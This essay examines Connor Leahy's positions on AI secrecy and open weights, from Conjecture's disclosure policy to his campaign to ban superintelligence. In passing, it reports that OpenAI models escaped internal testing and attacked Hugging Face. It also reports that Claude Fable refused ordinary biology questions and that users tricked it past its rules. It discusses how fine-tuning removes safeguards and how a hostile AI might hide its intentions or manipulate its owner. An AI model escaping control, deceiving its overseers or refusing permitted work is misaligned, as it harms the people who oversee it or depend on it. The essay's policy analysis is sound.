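Conjecture had published the policy partly so that other organisations would adopt something similar. According to the critique, the company reported that many had expressed support but none had publicly committed to a comparable policy. Some already had their own rules. Anthropic, an AI developer that also does safety research, weighed publications case by case and had a formal review for difficult ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Shlegeris had worked when he talked Leahy out of releasing GPT-2, had made non-disclosure its default before Conjecture existed. Conjecture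 was unusual in publishing its procedure in such detail.

### Whether Leahy changed his mind

The anonymous critics called Leahy's record on releasing models inconsistent because he had withheld his copy of GPT-2, then released models openly at EleutherAI, then adopted some of the strictest secrecy rules of any AI company at Conjecture. When another forum post made a similar claim, describing Conjecture as a change in his beliefs, Leahy replied that it was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing". He wrote that EleutherAI under his leadership had favoured releasing particular models for particular reasons, and had delayed or withheld some discoveries. The post's author removed the phrase about a change in his beliefs.

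The documents support Leahy on this point. In its 2021 essay, EleutherAI ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, and Leahy told Trazzi that the group had kept at least two advances in capabilities secret for a time. Conjecture allowed exceptions to its default of secrecy. Neither organisation believed in publishing everything or nothing. A sudden change of mind in early 2022 is also unlikely, because Leahy was helping to run EleutherAI when it released GPT-NeoX-20B and was still defending the group's releases after Conjecture had launched.

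Leahy gave Trazzi a more practical reason for starting a company. EleutherAI's volunteers were talented, but they had other jobs and often didn't do dull work such as fixing bugs. Paid staff would do that work, and a company could also keep secrets, which an open group could not.

The default did change. EleutherAI worked in public, so anyone with a worry had to speak up before the information spread. At Conjecture, one worried employee could have a project made secret, and publishing it then required the agreement of every member and most of the outside reviewers. The two systems can treat a clearly harmless or clearly dangerous result the same way, but they differ when nobody is sure. Conjecture wrote that some leaks would do little damage and others a great deal, and that it was usually impossible to know in advance which was which.

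Leahy's belief that the GPT-3 paper did 99% of the damage explains much of this. If he was right, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can release is a new idea, and a copy of a model that others already have matters much less. Someone who believes this could publish GPT-J and still hide a better training method. His conduct in 2019 fits the same rule of not being the first to release something. He published his GPT-2 weights about a week after OpenAI released the full model.

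The rule does not explain why Conjecture also withheld its models by default. The company did not intend to push the frontier of capabilities, so most of its models would presumably have been weaker than those of the leading laboratories, and by EleutherAI's reasoning many of them would have been reasonable to release. In April 2022 Leahy said only that the company had "the same plan" for models as for research. Conjecture also had a commercial reason to keep its models, since it was considering selling access to useful ones. Its default of withholding weights is therefore weak evidence of what Leahy believed about open weights in general.

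Conjecture's secrecy rules only appear to conflict with EleutherAI's claim that trying to contain the technology was futile. That claim concerned a design that OpenAI had already described in public, whereas Conjecture wanted to contain ideas that perhaps five people knew, which is possible at least for a while. If a rival would have the same idea six months later anyway, even perfect secrecy gains only six months. Leahy expected the dangerous ideas to be relatively simple, which suggests that the delay would often be short.

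Leahy could have become more cautious without changing his principles, because circumstances had also changed. In its reply to critics, Conjecture defended EleutherAI's releases as small models from before Chinchilla. The company did not elaborate, but the point is reasonable. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so after March 2022 a model's size was a poorer guide to how dangerous it was. Leahy was also giving more weight to AGI arriving soon. In 2021 he had expected it in five to 15 years, and by 2022 he thought that even a 30% chance of AGI within five years was enough to plan around.

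Leahy defended EleutherAI by saying that the large laboratories had understood scaling early without its help. That defence is harder to reconcile with the policy, which barred Conjecture's employees from even mentioning an interest in a published method for faster training, in case they drew attention to it. EleutherAI had spent two years publicly building ever larger models with a published design. If it was worth stopping a small start-up from drawing attention to such methods, the same reasoning applied to a popular open project.

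Leahy could answer that a seat belt is worth wearing even when a crash is unlikely. That argument is strong for an undiscovered idea, where a single leak might do great harm, but weaker for a method that the large laboratories can already read about. On his account, they hardly needed a start-up to point it out. Either those two rules were stricter than they needed to be, or EleutherAI's publicity did more harm than he admitted that summer.

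## Leahy's public opposition to open weights since 2023

Leahy's opposition to open weights has no clear starting date. In April 2022 he was still willing to release larger models through EleutherAI. By 2023 he was arguing publicly that posting some AI work online would give lethal technology to people who wanted to use it. He usually made this point as part of a broader argument that governments should stop anyone from building AI that nobody can control, whether or not its maker publishes the weights.

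### From a computing cap to a ban on superintelligence

The clearest early record of Leahy's opposition is a 2023 debate with George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. Both men expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hotz feared that a government or a few companies would have it and he would not, so he wanted open-source AI for everyone. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on how much computing power anyone could use to train a model.

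Hotz thought Leahy's limit was far too low. Leahy agreed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had almost no chance of threatening humanity's existence by itself. He had set the limit low because nobody knew how much computing a dangerous system would need, and he wanted a few years to find out. The limit would have applied equally to OpenAI, Google and anyone who planned to publish a model.

Leahy and Hotz came closest to discussing release in a thought experiment. Leahy asked Hotz to imagine that they had discovered an algorithm that made very powerful AI cheap. Hotz said he would post it online at once, because otherwise federal agents would seize it. Leahy got him to concede that some people who want humanity dead would then have it too. The example concerned an algorithm rather than a finished model, and Leahy had favoured keeping such ideas secret even while EleutherAI was publishing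 weights.

In 2024 Leahy, Alfour and colleagues published *The Compendium*, which collects their arguments about the race to AGI. Leahy discussed it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), and said that neither Anthropic nor any other private corporation should be building AGI, at least for the foreseeable future. He thought large technology companies now supplied most of the resources for building it. *The Compendium* sorts the people trying to build AGI into five groups, and open-source developers are not one of them.

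Leahy is now US director of ControlAI, a campaign group whose website, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. He set out the plan in a 2026 Modern CTO interview, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. Under the plan, trying to build superintelligence would be a crime even if the attempt failed, as trying to build a nuclear bomb is. Governments would also regulate the steps towards it, above all AI systems that build better AI systems without human help. The United States and China would check each other's compliance.

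ControlAI takes its definition of superintelligence from a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Leahy summarised it as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He accepted that this was broad, and compared AI development to driving through fog with a cliff somewhere ahead. He excluded many other kinds of AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

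Leahy did not mention open weights in the interview, and none of this bans them, but the rules on intermediate steps could amount to a ban for the strongest models. If a developer published a model that could do AI research by itself, every user could start the process that Leahy wants governments to supervise, so a regulator would probably have to forbid the release. The blogger Scott Alexander described this pattern in his essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He wrote that a few AI safety groups had proposed policies that would rule out open weights as a side effect, but he knew of none that had made the issue central to its campaigning.

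### Proliferation

Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who have a dangerous capability. Leahy told Hotz that more than a hundred actors already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they had the right software. Publishing that software would give them that capability.

If *N* actors hold a capability and each independently causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This formula illustrates the danger, though it is not Leahy's own.

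| Chance that each holder causes a catastrophe | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Nobody knows *p*, and Hotz rejected the formula's assumption that the holders do not affect one another. He agreed that a single superintelligent AI could seize a cloud company's computers, but thought it would fail if the company had an equally capable AI defending them. His argument implies that *p* falls as *N* grows. To keep the total risk from rising, ten times as many holders would each have to pose about a tenth of the risk. Hotz gave reasons to expect *p* to fall, but none to expect it to fall that much.

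Leahy replied that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence. He asked Hotz to imagine a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and that nobody could defend against. Hotz said that in such a world everyone was dead whatever they did. Leahy thought people might survive by agreeing not to build it.

Supporters of open weights answer that criminals will get powerful AI anyway and that defenders need it too. Defenders can often use a company's service instead, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines other ways to pursue the aims of open source without publishing everything. But a service's safeguards can also block legitimate work. Alexander complained that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had refused to answer ordinary biology questions, apparently because the company feared bioterrorism. A biologist working on a defence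 could face the same refusal, which she could avoid by using a model whose safeguards she could remove.

The formula fits misuse better than it fits Leahy's main fear, because if nobody can control a system, one holder is enough for a catastrophe. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) quotes him calling superintelligence "an adversary", not a weapon or tool, so it would not matter who built it first. A model can also do damage before anyone releases it, as happened on a small scale in July 2026. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped internal testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

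### Concentration of power

If only a few companies hold the weights, they decide who can use AI and for what. Alexander thinks open weights could decide whether people enter the age of AGI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". In July 2026 much of the industry backed open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The letter warned that outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails. Some signatories also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Amazon rents out computing power.

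Leahy shares the worry about concentration of power. He told Hotz that a superintelligence controlled by a sadist would in a sense be worse than one that killed everyone in pursuit of a pointless goal. His episode of the podcast *Eye on AI* (#158) is subtitled "The Unspoken Risks of Centralizing AI Power", and its notes list the monopolisation of AI and the safety of open-source AI as topics.

Leahy responds that the companies should not have AGI either. He told the Future of Life Institute that he should not get to decide whether humanity ever builds it, and that it would be close to evil for anyone to impose that choice by building it first. He said humanity should decide democratically. In 2026 he complained to Modern CTO that the decision currently fell to whoever acted first.

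He also doubts that publishing a superintelligent system would give ordinary people any power. Hotz believed that an AI would be on the side of whoever owned the computer and ran the software. Leahy expected a very capable system to manipulate its owner unless somebody had solved the hard technical problem of making it care about people. If he is right, people would only be getting copies of a system that nobody controls.

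This is a good answer for superintelligence but a poor one for the models people use now. Their owners can largely control them, and owning one protects a business from a supplier that raises prices or closes its account. A ban on superintelligence would leave the existing companies' power in place, and could increase it if regulators blocked open models capable of AI research but let companies keep similar ones for internal use. Leahy's plan would avoid this only if governments enforced it as strictly inside the companies as outside them.

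Hotz's deeper objection was that a government strong enough to enforce such a ban would be the tyranny he feared. He suggested limiting any one organisation to a share of the world's computing power, perhaps 20%. Leahy called this sensible if everyone had similar software, but he thought some developers' software was far better. On enforcement, he replied that people can agree to give up freedoms they would hardly miss, such as the freedom to build a doomsday device. Hotz pointed out that people also want AI for many harmless purposes, which makes restrictions on it harder to accept than a ban on doomsday devices.

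### Diffusion

Leahy made his most direct argument about published weights to the Future of Life Institute. He thought much of the difference between a chatbot and AGI would come from scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks. He often joked that AGI would be the next GPT plus a thousand lines of Python code, which anyone with a good enough model could try to write.

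Leahy said AGI would be easier to build with Llama 3, which Meta had published, than with Llama 2. He thought a dedicated group with Llama 3, some consumer graphics cards and a lot of luck might already be able to build it. He still thought a large company would probably get there first by training an enormous model, but he would not have been surprised if open-source developers did, because they try stranger ideas than companies with much to lose. He said some open-source work had surprised him, but declined to say which when the interviewer asked.

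Two years later, nobody is known to have built AGI on a model of that class. This counts a little against Leahy's claim, though the claim is hard to test because he allowed for so much luck. Alexander doubts the mechanism. He opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that would let anyone run their own frontier laboratory. Instead, people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it as its developers can. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3-like models also suggested that open weights mainly helped people build applications.

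Developers can also build scaffolding around a closed model, but the company can see what they are doing and cut them off. Someone with the weights can retrain the model and work unobserved. The diffusion argument therefore supports supervising powerful agents in general, and it counts against open weights mainly because they make supervision so hard.

Leahy's estimate also complicates his case against open weights. If Llama 3 was already sufficient, the main ingredient is on many people's computers, and withholding later models cannot remove it. He could reply that each stronger model reduces the skill and luck required. That is plausible, but it is a better argument for slowing the spread of capable models than for expecting restrictions on weights alone to contain AGI.

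### Irreversibility

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the developer cannot restore any safeguards that users remove. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that users can remove such safeguards fairly easily with further training.

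Leahy told Modern CTO that the White House had recently taken Claude Fable offline because users could trick it into doing things its maker had forbidden, and that he had heard it would return that day. He was making a different point, but the episode is also relevant to open weights. Officials could withdraw the model and later reverse their decision because Anthropic still held the weights, whereas they could not have withdrawn an open model in the same way.

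The permanence of a release is a reason to wait only if waiting could teach people something that would change the decision, and if nobody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime. The benefit of waiting therefore depends heavily on other developers. As an invented example, suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously harmful, that six months of testing has a 50% chance of revealing this, and that there is a 20% chance that nobody else publishes a similar model during those months. If these are independent, waiting prevents the harm with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. The probability would be 5% if there were no competitors, and zero if a rival was certain to publish.

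Months of testing may be enough to find out whether a model is good at hacking, but Leahy most wants to learn how to control superintelligence. He told Modern CTO that this might take three generations of the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers. On that view, delaying the release of one model achieves little, and only the long halt to development he is asking for would provide enough time.

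### How far open models are behind

Alexander thinks open weights pose a limited threat of AI takeover because the best open models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. If the closed models are aligned, they and their developers will have about six months to warn people and prepare defences.

Other recent estimates of the gap are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months. In one general ranking on 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

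Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but this is a poor forecast because a new closed model often widens the gap again. The comparison also leaves out models that companies use only internally, which may be further ahead.

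A gap of four or six months between closed models and their open equivalents gives people a warning only if they can trust the closed models and act on what they learn. Leahy doesn't think they can trust them, and Alexander agrees that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If a closed model escapes control first, the gap will not help. The danger of a takeover comes first from the most advanced closed models, which is a good reason for Leahy to campaign against superintelligence rather than against open weights in particular.

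Alexander worries more about misuse, but he would wait before restricting open weights. He expects the first serious hacks or small AI-assisted biological attacks to provoke a strong government reaction, and thinks campaigning earlier would waste political goodwill. He admits that AI might improve so quickly that no small attack comes before a very large one. He would not wait in the case of superintelligence, because a hostile system would hide its intentions until it could win.

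Leahy has less faith in warnings of any kind. He told Modern CTO that there had been one every couple of months and nothing had happened. He thinks 99% of the political work has to come before the event, so that the bills and public pressure are ready. The two positions partly overlap, since preparing a bill does not require passing it early. But if Leahy is right about how slowly governments react, Alexander's plan could allow several harmful releases before anyone acts, and nobody could recall those models.

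### Restraint in one country

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the most important releases of each year. His four for 2023 came from Meta and the French company Mistral, while his four for 2026 are all Chinese, three from Zhipu's GLM series and one, Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say that China's embrace of open weights is helping it close the gap with the United States.

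If American developers stopped publishing weights, people everywhere could still download these models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on using Chinese models could keep them out of American companies, but it would do little to stop criminals or people abroad from using them. An American company that withholds its best model delays an open equivalent by perhaps four months, based on the numbers above.

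Slowing the closed frontier might have a larger effect. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, and as Willison reports, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training one model on another's answers. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on distillation, they would also slow down if American companies stopped building stronger models. They could still progress independently, so American restraint would only delay them.

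Leahy's proposal for mutual inspection at least addresses this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also proposes an international halt to dangerous advances, with continued access to current, safe uses of AI. Leahy argues that a country that builds superintelligence will destroy itself, which gives any government that believes him a selfish reason to stop. He has no similar argument for withholding today's weights. China appears to benefit from publishing them, and any catastrophe they cause could happen elsewhere.
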